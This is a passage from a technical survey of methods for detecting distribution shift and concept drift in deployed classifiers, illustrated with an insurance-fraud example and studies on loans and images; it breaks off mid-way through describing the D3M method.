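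Leong's scan martingale, which runs 50 overlapping betting tests, raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams for every classifier, with the same settings throughout. But Leong drew those streams at random from the 500 scores that also served as the reference, so they contained no new sources, sessions or cycles. Singh's 30-day test had the same limitation. Leong warns that real traffic is correlated and that harmless drift will trigger the scan martingale, and suggests investigating its alarms rather than acting on them automatically.

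The scan martingale was also less sensitive than the KS test for the two larger classifiers. When the share of shifted prompts gradually rose to 20%, the martingale detected the change in 13% of streams for Llama Guard and 30% for ShieldGemma, while the KS test detected it in 97% and 100%.

An operator who knows where each prompt comes from can keep a separate reference window for each source. For ServeGen's large customers, this would keep one customer's busy night from looking like a change in everyone's requests. But a new customer has no reference window, and separate tests cannot detect a change in the customers' shares of the traffic.

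### Tests that take the context into account

Separate reference windows become impractical when the context is continuous, such as temperature, or combines several variables. Cobb and Van Looveren's method handles such cases with a single test. The operator names a context C that may vary freely, and the test checks whether the distribution of the monitored statistic S, such as the score, is still the same for a given context:

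P_ref(S | C = c) = P_recent(S | C = c), for every context c that occurs in the recent data

The method borrows from research on medical treatments, where patients who receive a drug may differ from those who do not. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the contexts of a quarter of the recent samples.
2. For each of these contexts, compute a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the remaining recent samples and the reference samples, with weights that let only samples from similar contexts count. Average the results.
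3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a sample belongs to the recent window.
4. Reassign all samples to the two windows at random according to these probabilities, and repeat the calculation. After 100 repetitions, the p-value is the share of results larger than the original one.

The third step is needed because a plain shuffle would spread night and day samples evenly over both windows. If the real recent window contains only night samples, even an ordinary night would look extreme compared with the shuffled results.

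Cobb and Van Looveren simulated a statistic whose average equals the context, with 1,000 samples in each window. They then halved the spread of the context in the recent window and left everything else unchanged. An ordinary MMD test at the 5% level would have raised a false alarm in at least 96 of 100 runs. The p-values of the context-aware test were evenly distributed, as they should be when there is no real change to detect.

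They also compared their context-aware test with a formal version of the matched reference, which draws reference samples whose contexts resemble the recent ones. The matched reference gave reasonably accurate p-values in the simulation just described, but not in two harder experiments, where the context was an estimated probability of group membership in one and a list of six class probabilities in the other. It was also less sensitive to real change. In one simulation, the recent contexts formed two groups, like noon and midnight, and the statistic shifted by half a standard deviation in one of them. With 256 samples per window, the context-aware test scored 0.85 at separating changed from unchanged runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The matched reference scored 0.67 because it also compared samples from one group with samples from the other, which added noise.

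When the context is the probability that a sample belongs to a known group, the test ignores changes in the groups' shares and checks only for changes within groups. In another experiment, the context was an image classifier's predictions, and the test compared the features of images with similar predictions. Conditioning on predictions does not work for a detector that monitors only those predictions, because it leaves nothing to compare.

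The test is designed to ignore any change that the context explains. If the insurer uses the hour as context, the test misses fraud moving from day to night as long as night claims look as they did before. The method also needs reference data for every recent context, so it cannot test claims from a mobile app that the insurer launched last week. The operator also has to know in advance which variation is harmless. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* observes that little research has addressed how operators can specify which changes a detector should report.

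### Inputs that only track time

Some inputs, such as the claim number or the date, never repeat. Adversarial validation and similar detectors can separate any two windows perfectly by the claim number alone, even if nothing else has changed. Oda therefore says such inputs must be left out. The hour of the day, however, recurs in every window that covers a full day, so it can serve as a context.

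A detector that monitors the classifier's scores has this problem only if the classifier uses such an input. In that case, leaving the date out of the detector hides a real risk, because the classifier now receives dates later than any in its training data. The insurer would do better to remove the date from the fraud classifier as well.

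## How does overlap between classes mislead detectors that watch confidence?

An honest insurance claim and a fraudulent one can have exactly the same details. A classifier given only those details cannot tell them apart, however many examples it trains on. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the classifier has learned, for instance about a type of claim missing from its training data, and it shrinks when the training data includes such claims.

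Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, showed the difference between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs with Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes some with several plausible labels. As they trained a neural network on larger parts of the set, the test images became more familiar, measured by how densely the training data surrounded them, but the entropy of the network's predictions hardly changed.

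A neural network typically produces its probabilities with the softmax function, which rescales raw scores to add up to 1. The highest probability is the network's confidence, and it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A confidence of 0.55 may belong to a familiar but ambiguous claim or to one unlike any in the training data. Confidence is also erratic on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can give the same unfamiliar image low, high or intermediate entropy.

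### A classifier with nothing left to learn

Suppose half of the claims in one line of business are fraudulent, and the classifier sees a single number x for each claim. Among honest claims, x is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Among fraudulent claims, the mean is +1. The ratio of the two densities at x is e^(2x), so the true probability of fraud is

P(fraud | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

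Suppose the classifier has learned this function exactly. It has no epistemic uncertainty, but the classes overlap around x = 0. MD3's usual uncertain region, where the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, runs from x = −0.55 to x = 0.55 and contains 26.5% of claims. The classifier predicts fraud when x is above zero and is wrong 15.9% of the time, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve.

In Case A, 20% of the claims start coming from a new product and are hard to judge. Their x has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the probability of fraud at each x is unchanged. About 73% of these new claims fall in the uncertain region, and the classifier gets 32.5% of all the new claims wrong.

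In Case B, the new 20% are blatant. Their x has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, and the probability of fraud at each x is again unchanged. Almost none fall in the uncertain region, and the classifier misclassifies only 0.4% of them.

| | Before | Case A: ambiguous claims | Case B: clear-cut claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin density | 26.5% | 35.8% | 21.2% |
| Change in standard errors, 500 claims | | +4.7 | −2.7 |
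| Classifier's error | 15.9% | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowest error any rule could reach | 15.9% | 19.2% | 12.8% |

Suppose each window holds 500 claims and the reference value is known exactly. A two-sided test at the 5% level then raises an alarm about 99% of the time in Case A and 78% in Case B.

### Which of these alarms is false?

Neither is a chance alarm, because the claims really have changed. In Case A, the error rose by 3.3 percentage points, so whether the alarm is false under Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition depends on how large an increase the insurer tolerates. An insurer that tolerates an increase of 5 points would call it a harmless-change alarm, and one that tolerates only 2 would call it correct.

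Retraining doesn't help even the stricter insurer, because P(Y|X) is unchanged and the old boundary at zero is still the best. Oda recommends retraining only for real drift, and reweighting the training data or recalibrating the scores when only P(X) has changed. In Case A, reweighting and recalibrating don't help either, because the scores are already exact. The insurer could instead collect another piece of information that separates the classes, or send the ambiguous claims to investigators.

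MD3 checks labels before confirming a drift, but this would not reliably prevent the mistake. With 500 labelled claims and θ = 2, it confirms a drift when measured accuracy has fallen by more than about 3.3 points, which is almost exactly the true fall. MD3 would therefore retrain about half the time, replacing the best possible boundary with one estimated from 500 claims.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate a predictor's total error from its regret, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Regret is the part that better training could remove. It is zero in both cases, so a detector that tracked it would raise no alarm. Measuring regret, however, requires the true probability of each label. Paplhám and colleagues approximate these probabilities using images that many people have labelled, but insurers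 rarely have data labelled this way.

In Case B the classifier has become more accurate, so the alarm is false however little loss the insurer tolerates. The insurer may still want to know about a wave of blatant fraud among its customers, but it doesn't need a warning about its classifier.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from testing detectors on networks that predict from tables of data without being retrained for each table. On the census data that Singh also used, the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet monitors of the highest softmax probability and of entropy raised an alarm every time.

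### Splitting the uncertainty with an ensemble

One proposed remedy is to monitor only the epistemic part. An ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, offers a way to estimate it:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty and grows as the models disagree. Suppose four models all give a claim a 50% probability of fraud. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If two models give 95% and two give 5%, the average probability is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.71 bits are now epistemic. A detector that uses only the averaged score could not distinguish the two claims.

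In the example with overlapping classes, the split removes most of the reaction to ambiguity. Suppose the insurer uses an ensemble of logistic regression models, each trained on a large sample. By a standard approximation, their average mutual information rises by only about 4% in Case A, while margin density rises by 35%. With 500 claims, though, a 4% rise is about 2.6 standard errors, so a test for any change would often still raise an alarm. In Case B, mutual information falls by about 16% because the models give similar predictions for blatant fraud, and a two-sided test would easily detect that drop.

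Real ensembles separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on two image collections. Twelve of these methods produce a range of predictions for each image, which the formula can split. On ImageNet, the larger collection, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

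Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the models have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas. Paplhám and colleagues are more cautious, noting that if a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs, the true quantities are correlated as well, so a high correlation need not mean the method has failed.

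Mucsányi and colleagues got better results by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.15. The distance measure was best at detecting corrupted images, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

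However, distance from the training data is a poor guide to harm. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of the new density to the old one, which does not depend on the model's errors. That ratio is about 3 at the center of Case A's new claims (x = 0) and about 29 at the center of Case B's (x = 3). The claims that make the classifier look better therefore stand out much more than those that make it look worse.

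Nguyen and colleagues got similar results when they compared confidence and distance measures on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 inputs and thresholds meant to allow 5% chance alarms. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, so they would have classed Case A as harmless. The table averages their results over the seven shifts of each kind.

| Signal | Alarms on harmless shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
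|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 55% | 95% |
| Softmax entropy | 58% | 96% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 86% | 86% |

Both distance measures raised more alarms than confidence on harmless shifts and fewer on harmful ones, but confidence still raised alarms on more than half of the harmless batches.

### Do better uncertainty estimates make better alarms?

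Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) tested this question in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, using seven real data streams covering gas sensors, electricity prices, outdoor images and flying insects. They trained a neural network on the first 5% of each stream and fed the entropy of its later predictions to ADWIN, the detector with an adjustable window. After each alarm, they retrained the network on the original 5% plus the most recent 1%.

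They compared five ways of producing the predictions:

- The basic method uses one unmodified network.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages 100 predictions, each with a random part of the network switched off.
- The ensemble averages three networks.
- SWAG averages 100 networks drawn from a distribution fitted during training.
- ASH uses a single network but discards 60% of the activity in a late layer.

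Winter and colleagues judged each method by the resulting classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The table shows their results averaged over the seven streams.

| Method | Coefficient without retraining | Coefficient with retraining after alarms | Retrainings in total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.28 | 0.42 | 144 | 114 minutes |
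| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.42 | 170 | 122 minutes |
| Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.42 | 157 | 261 minutes |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.43 | 167 | 151 minutes |
| ASH | 0.28 | 0.42 | 143 | 115 minutes |

The simplest method worked as well as the others and was among those that needed the least computation. SWAG's probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the others' on nearly every stream, but this did not noticeably improve the alarms. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier raises alarms in Cases A and B, so better calibration could not have prevented them.

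The study does not show whether the epistemic part alone would work better, because all five methods used the entropy of the final prediction, which combines both kinds of uncertainty. It also did not count false alarms. As a control, it retrained the network equally often but at evenly spaced or random times. Retraining on SWAG alarms gave clearly better predictions on three streams, evenly spaced retraining was clearly better on two, and timing made little difference on the other two. Much of the gain in the table may therefore come from retraining often rather than at the right moment.

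Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested a score meant to isolate the epistemic part of uncertainty. A second model predicts the first model's error on each input, and the detector pools these predictions over a batch. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the pooled score reached 0.955 at separating corrupted batches from clean ones in a test on 10,000 images, but only about 0.55 at identifying the days when a model's stock rankings failed. Sanderink had at most 100 stocks to pool each day, and their errors were correlated, which left little independent information.

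### Alarms in one direction only

A simpler remedy is to raise an alarm only when uncertainty increases. A one-sided test of margin density does this, and it raises no alarm in Case B. With 500 claims and the same 5% level, it also raises an alarm after a smaller increase, 3.2 percentage points instead of 3.9. It still raises an alarm in Case A, because uncertainty really has increased there.

*Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses a one-sided test for single inputs, which treats an input as suspect only when confidence is low, but it describes such tests as poorly suited to detecting a change in distribution. In Case A, each new claim looks like an ordinary ambiguous one, and only the number of such claims is unusual.

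A one-sided test misses failures in which the classifier is confident and wrong. Suppose the new claims in Case B were honest. The classifier would mark nearly all of them as fraud and its error would reach 32.7%, but the margin density would still be 21.2%. A two-sided test would usually raise an alarm, and a one-sided test almost never would. For this reason, Sethi and Kantardzic made MD3 react to falls in margin density as well as rises.

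An operator can choose between the two tests by asking which mistake would do more harm. If confident errors are rare and easy to discover in other ways, the one-sided test avoids many needless investigations. In fraud detection, ignoring a fall in uncertainty is risky because criminals look for claims that the classifier confidently accepts.

### The prediction-uncertainty index

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose a different quantity to monitor:

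u = 1 − (probability the classifier gave to the true class)

Despite its name, this prediction-uncertainty index needs the true label of every input. It is an alternative to counting mistakes, but operators without labels can't use it.

The PUDD detector tries splitting the recent data into an older and a newer part at every possible point. For each split, it groups the correctly classified inputs by their index, puts all the misclassified inputs in one separate group, and compares the two parts with a chi-squared test. If the smallest p-value falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the older data.

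Lu and colleagues prove that if the proportions in these groups are identical in both parts, the error rates are identical too. The reverse does not hold, so the index can reveal a change while the error rate stays the same. They present this as an advantage because it may give early warning, but it is a drawback for an operator who wants fewer alarms about harmless changes.

In case B, labelled claims fall into three groups: those the classifier gets right with a probability above 75%, those it gets right with a lower probability, and those it gets wrong. Their shares move from 67.4%, 16.7% and 15.9% to 73.8%, 13.4% and 12.8%. With 1,000 claims in each part, X² is about 10 and the p-value about 0.7%, which raises an alarm at the loosest of the three thresholds Lu and colleagues tried, 10⁻¹, but not at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. With 3,000 claims in each part, the same change in shares raises an alarm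 at all three, although the classifier has improved.

PUDD includes a check that could prevent some of these alarms. According to the paper's text, it skips the test when the mistakes in the older part have a higher average index than those in the newer part, but the pseudocode reverses the inequality. In Case B, neither version would make much difference, because the new claims cause almost no mistakes and the two averages would be nearly equal.

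Lu and colleagues argue that the chi-squared test keeps the extra sensitivity from producing false alarms. But the test limits only alarms caused by chance, and only for one cut at a time. PUDD takes the smallest p-value over all cuts without correcting for their number, so its rate of chance alarms is higher than the threshold is meant to allow.

The experiments compared PUDD with seven classic detectors that also use labels, on streams with known or suspected drift. When the classifiers kept learning from each new batch, PUDD gave the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier. Lu and colleagues did not report false alarms, and accuracy after retraining measures them only indirectly, since needless retraining may do little damage. The strictest threshold gave the best accuracy most often, which they take as a sign of PUDD's sensitivity, but it could equally mean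 that the looser thresholds triggered needless retraining.

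## What can outputs alone never show about a change?

Lu and colleagues' index needs the true label of every input, and so does any direct count of a classifier's mistakes. No statistic computed from the outputs can replace those labels. A trained classifier computes its outputs only from the inputs, so the outputs contain no information about the true labels that isn't already in the inputs.

### When the inputs stay the same

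The classifier in the earlier example sees one number x for each claim and gets 15.9% of claims wrong. If the insurer starts counting smaller exaggerations as fraud, the probability of fraud at x could rise from 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) to 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x+1))) while the claims stay the same. The classifier would still put its boundary at x = 0, pass many claims that now count as fraud, and get 24.6% wrong.

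Each claim still gets the same score as it would have before the change. The KS distance, the margin density and the shares of predicted classes therefore keep their old distributions. A test at the 5% level still raises an alarm in 5% of comparisons, as it would if nothing had changed.

Sanderink proves a bound that covers every detector of this kind. Let δ be the total variation distance between a batch of inputs before and after the change, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A detector that uses only scores computed from the inputs then satisfies

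balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + δ) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed batches that the detector flags and the share of unchanged batches that it doesn't. At δ = 0.1, no such detector can exceed 55%. If P(X) stays the same and the inputs are independent, δ is 0 and the limit is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The proof combines two known facts. The best possible test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of (1 + distance) / 2, and computing a score from an input cannot increase the distance between two distributions.

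Researchers on data streams had long distinguished real from virtual drift, so Sanderink does not present the case δ = 0 as new. The paper adds a check on images, in which the pooled score that separated corrupted batches from clean ones at 0.955 fell to exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. Nguyen and colleagues saw much the same with their own label-free monitor. Concept shift cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but detection stayed within 0.03 of its baseline on nine of ten datasets.

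The bound applies to whole batches. If fraudsters start filing near-identical claims in groups, each claim may still follow the old distribution while the batch does not, and a detector that measures correlations could detect the change. The bound also assumes a fixed model. If an insurer retrains its model on new labels, the scores will contain information about the true labels. The bound still holds for language models that choose their answers at random, because the random draws don't depend on the true labels.

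### Two worlds with the same data

A detector without labels can detect a change in P(X), but not whether the change made the classifier less accurate. In Case B of the previous section, a new product brought claims with x around 3. The classifier's error falls to 12.8% if the old rule still holds for these claims and rises to 32.7% if they are honest. The inputs and scores are identical either way.

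Any detector that uses only unlabelled data therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. For the margin density test with 500 claims, that probability is 78%, so it raises a false alarm 78% of the time in the world where the old rule holds and misses the failure 22% of the time in the world where the claims are honest. Another detector could lower one error rate only by raising the other, because the two always add up to 100%, however many unlabelled claims it uses.

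For any batch, the same construction gives one possible world where every prediction is right and another where every prediction is wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on which classifiers are possible, accuracy on new data can be worked out from labelled old data and unlabelled new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X).

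*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the argument to detectors that flag single unusual inputs. Ordinary data whose scores have drifted upwards and outliers that resemble the upper end of ordinary data can produce the same unlabelled sample. Suppose a detector must keep its false-positive rate at α in either case, and outliers make up a share π of the window. In the worst case, the detector cannot guarantee to keep more than

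α / (π + α · (1 − π))

of the power that a detector with labels would have. With α at 5% and 10% outliers, that is about 34%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) and several other papers propose methods that flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. Such a method has to rule out one of the two worlds by assumption.

### The assumptions that rule out a world

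One common assumption is that P(Y|X) has stayed the same (virtual drift). The insurer can then weight its old labelled claims to match the new mix and estimate the model's error from them. A competing assumption is that the cases within each class still look the same (label shift), in which case the insurer first estimates the new class shares. Garg and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions fit the same data.

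Suppose the insurer wants to avoid accusing honest customers, so it flags a claim only if x is above 1, the point where the probability of fraud reaches 88%. Honest claims still center on −1 and fraudulent ones on +1, in equal numbers. The classifier gets 26.1% of claims wrong, mostly by missing fraud. Then the distribution of x changes so that 80% of claims come from the bell curve around +1.

| Assumption | Share of fraud now | Classifier's error now |
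|---|---|---|
| P(Y\|X) has stayed the same | 67% | 29.5% |
| The cases within each class look the same | 80% | 40.5% |

An insurer that tolerates a loss of 5 points would ignore this change under one assumption and act on it under the other. Garg and colleagues say that the two errors differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because both errors would be 15.9% with the cut-off at x = 0. Their main conclusion, that no method of estimating accuracy can work for all kinds of shift, still holds.

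Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. If the new x values do not fit any mixture of the two bell curves, label shift alone cannot explain them. But a good fit does little to prove label shift, as the example shows. Similarly, according to *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a deviation from the reference indicates new class shares if we assume P(X|Y) is fixed, and a new P(Y|X) if we assume P(X) is fixed.

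Another way to estimate accuracy is to use the classifier's confidence. If its probabilities are calibrated, so that claims with a score of 0.9 are fraudulent 90% of the time, the average confidence gives the accuracy. In the scenario where the new product's claims are honest, this method would still estimate an error of 12.8%, and no score would look unusual. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on their training distribution are seldom calibrated on a new one. They propose a confidence-based method but concede that it must fail on some shifts.

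Another option is to restrict the possible true rules, for instance to those that the classifier's own family of models could learn. Logistic regression on x can only make fraud steadily more or steadily less likely as x rises. Every such model that fits the old claims classifies a claim at x = 3 as fraudulent, so the models agree and the insurer sees no reason to worry. But if the new product insures boats, and honest boat claims have a high x, the true probability of fraud rises with x and then falls. Logistic regression on x cannot represent that rule, so the models' agreement is not evidence that they are right.

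Restricting the kind of shift has the same weakness. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the answer is unique if only the labels and a few features have shifted. But a narrow family of shifts doesn't always ensure a unique answer. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different members of one such family can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs. A fitting procedure that favors simple shifts will still report a single answer, even though the data don't rule out the others.

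### What detectors can guarantee

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that a universal detector, one that works on every possible stream given enough data, exists for changes in P(X). They treat the arrival time T of each input as another variable. P(X) changes if and only if X and T are statistically dependent, and good general tests of independence exist.

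According to the survey by Hinder and colleagues quoted earlier, such a detector only has to be more likely to raise an alarm on any stream with drift than on any stream without it, once it has enough data. There is no upper limit on how much data it may need to find a drift, because drifts can be arbitrarily small.

Real drift is harder to detect. It exists if and only if Y still depends on T once X is known. Testing for it requires comparing the labels of similar claims from different times, but when X is continuous, no two claims are exactly alike. Hinder and colleagues cite a 2020 result that no useful test of this kind works for all distributions. So no universal detector of real drift can exist without assumptions, even with labels.

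Tracking a model's errors doesn't solve this problem. Thirteen claims can be labelled in 8,192 ways. For rules that put a single cut-off on x and flag one side of it, a counting argument shows that there are at most about 4,370 combinations of rule and number of mistakes. At least two sets of labels must therefore share both the best rule and its error. If the true labels change from one of these sets to the other, real drift has occurred, but the best rule and its number of mistakes stay the same.

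A model that is too simple to fit all the data may need retraining even when only P(X) changes. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with support vector machines and linear regression, but not with decision trees or nearest-neighbor models.

These results are less discouraging in practice, because an operator such as an insurer rarely needs to find every real drift. It needs to know whether its own classifier makes more mistakes than it tolerates, and it can measure that directly with a random sample of labelled claims.

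### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the argument on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A logistic regression model trained on the 2008 loans scored the loans of each later year up to 2018. Four label-free monitors compared each year with 2008: the population stability index (PSI) of the scores, the PSI of the input features, the entropy of the predictions, and a KS test on confidence. The overall severity was a weighted count of the monitors that raised an alarm.

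Solozobov then altered copies of the data. One copy had random noise in three features, including income. Another had the same noise and some flipped labels, so that loans in default counted as repaid and vice versa. A third had only flipped labels. The results for 2013 are typical.

| Version of the 2013 data | PSI of scores | PSI of features | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.029 | 1.890 | critical |
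| Noise in three features | 1.211 | 1.944 | critical |
| Same noise, 20% of labels flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | critical |
| 25% of labels flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | critical |

Flipping labels changed none of the metrics in any of the ten years. The result was guaranteed because the monitors never use labels, and Solozobov calls it a structural verification rather than a discovery. His earlier study of 590,540 online purchases found the same pattern.

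In the row with no injected change, severity was already critical in 2011 and stayed critical through 2018. Solozobov argues that the raw metrics can still separate injected damage from natural drift, but that comparison needs an undamaged copy of the same year's data, which no lender has. The injected noise raised the feature PSI by 0.054 in 2013, while the same metric fell by 0.4 between 2013 and 2014 without any injected noise.

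We also can't tell how many of these alarms were false, because the study didn't measure the model's accuracy. The model may well have become worse, since defaults rose from 13% of loans in 2009 to 27% in 2017. At least one monitor had a poor threshold. It raised an alarm when entropy exceeded 0.5, but a model that gave every borrower the 13% average risk of 2009 would have an entropy of 0.56. The study is also a stress test, because few lenders would use a model from 2008 for ten years without retraining it.

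Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could cover the blind spot. Sanderink's bound rules this out for fixed models, because their disagreement also depends only on the inputs. The approach could work if the insurer had trained one of the models on recent labels.

### Does real drift usually change the inputs?

Defenders of label-free monitoring reply that pure real drift is rare. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), unsupervised detectors rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. Tan and colleagues call this combination mixture drift, and it can be detected without labels.

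For label shift, a proof by Lipton and colleagues supports the reply. It shows that a change in the class shares also changes the predicted shares. The change in the inputs can be small, though. When fraud doubled in the earlier insurer example, the share of claims on young policies rose only from 11.5% to 13%. A test at the 5% level comparing this share in two windows of 2,000 claims would detect the change about 30% of the time.

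Evidence from real streams is thin. In the four cybersecurity datasets of Sethi and Kantardzic, margin density detected most of the natural drift that hurt accuracy, which supports the reply for spam and intrusions. Their other six datasets don't count as evidence for it, because the drift in them was created by altering the inputs. In a stream experiment by Hinder and colleagues, a label-free detector caught most real drifts, but this doesn't count either, because the experiment was designed so that every real drift came with a virtual one.

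Sanderink's stock-ranking model lost its predictive value in 2021 and 2024 while market volatility stayed normal, and its pooled scores were little help in spotting the bad days. With so few stocks, however, a real change in the inputs could have gone unnoticed. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on the 4CR dataset, and none of those that relied on unlabelled data raised an alarm.

Even if the reply were entirely true, it would only mean fewer missed failures. False alarms depend on the converse, whether a change in P(X) usually comes with harm. Suppose the insurer's inputs change noticeably in ten weeks of a year, and the classifier gets worse in one of them. A perfect detector of changes in P(X) would catch that failure but also raise nine alarms for harmless changes.

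## Can harmless changes be filtered out without labels?

A neural network trained to read handwritten digits at a few angles can often read them at others. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained one on digits turned by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle from −5 to 85. Suppose a post office uses such a network and its scanner slips, so all the pictures arrive turned by 50 degrees. A test that compares the new pictures with the old ones will raise an alarm every day until someone straightens the scanner, although the mail still goes to the right addresses.

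Filtering out harmless changes requires judging whether the classifier still works on the new inputs. Unlabelled data alone can't show this, so every method below also relies on an assumption.

### Models that are free to disagree

Many models fit the same training data about equally well. They have to give similar answers where the training data are dense, but they can differ elsewhere. If they agree on the new inputs, the training data presumably determine the answer there too. If they can easily be made to disagree, the deployed classifier's predictions on those inputs are partly arbitrary.

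Detectron, the method that Ginsberg and colleagues propose, turns this idea into a test by training rivals to the deployed classifier:

1. Start from a copy of the classifier and continue its training with two goals. On the old labelled data, the rival should predict the true labels. On a batch of N recent inputs, it should predict any class except the one the classifier chose.
2. Give each recent input a weight of 1/(N + 1), so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more old example right.
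3. Stop if the rival's accuracy on held-out old data falls by more than 5 percentage points.
4. Set aside the recent inputs on which the rival disagrees, and train another rival on the rest, up to a total of five.
5. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one rival disagreed with the classifier.
6. Repeat all of this with 100 batches of N unseen old inputs. Raise an alarm if the recent share is higher than 95% of the old ones.

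Training has to stop early because a large network can eventually learn to disagree about anything, including old inputs. Once the disagreement reaches 100% for both kinds of batch, the test cannot distinguish them.

The fraud classifier with overlapping classes flags claims with x above 0 and gets 15.9% of old claims wrong. Suppose its rival flags claims with x above 0.5. The rival gets 18.8% of old claims wrong, which is within Detectron's limit, and the two disagree on the 12.1% of old claims that lie between 0 and 0.5. In Case B, 20% of claims come from a new product with x around 3, and both models flag nearly all of these. Their disagreement falls to 9.7%, and Detectron ignores falls, so it raises no alarm. The two-sided margin density test raised one 78% of the time in this case. Detectron's result is correct if the old rule holds for the new product. If the new claims are honest,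 the disagreement is also 9.7%, and Detectron raises no alarm even though the classifier gets 32.7% of claims wrong.

In Case A, where the new claims are ambiguous, the share of claims on which the models disagree rises to 16.5%. With 500 claims, a one-sided 5% test on this share would raise an alarm about 89% of the time, even though no retraining could improve the classifier. Models that put the boundary in different places disagree more often whenever more claims fall near it.

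### The choice of model family

Detectron depends on the assumption that the rivals' family of models is about as flexible as the true boundary requires. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a curved, quadratic boundary. Rivals with straight boundaries can't disagree enough for the test to detect even a distant shift. Quadratic rivals disagree on the distant shift but not on a nearby one, while rivals with more complex boundaries disagree on both.

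Suppose the new product's claims have x around 6 instead of 3. Fewer than two in 100,000 old claims lie above 5. Every logistic regression model that fits the old claims flags the new ones, so logistic rivals agree and there is no alarm. A neural network could call everything above 5 honest without making more mistakes on the old data, so neural rivals can disagree on all of the new claims and raise an alarm. If the old rule still holds, that alarm is false, because the deployed classifier is right about nearly all of the new claims and its overall error falls to 12.7%. Whether the same claims raise an alarm can therefore depend on the family of models used.

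Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if some set of models that do well on the old data disagree with one another more often on the new data. By that definition, the neural rivals' alarm is correct, but an insurer who defines harm as a loss of accuracy would consider it false.

Detectron's experiments include no harmless shifts, so they don't test whether it can tell harmless shifts from harmful ones. They used heart patients from other countries, a newly collected set of everyday images (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue scans from a new hospital (Camelyon17). Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the images and from 93% to 81% on the scans, and the heart model became much worse at ranking patients by risk. Detectron was calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate on batches in which nothing has changed, so that rate doesn't cover harmless shifts.

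### D3M: random draws instead of rivals

Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' records for that purpose. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which does most of the work before launch:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian. For each class, this layer gives a bell curve of plausible raw scores instead of a single score. The network predicts the class with the highest average probability.
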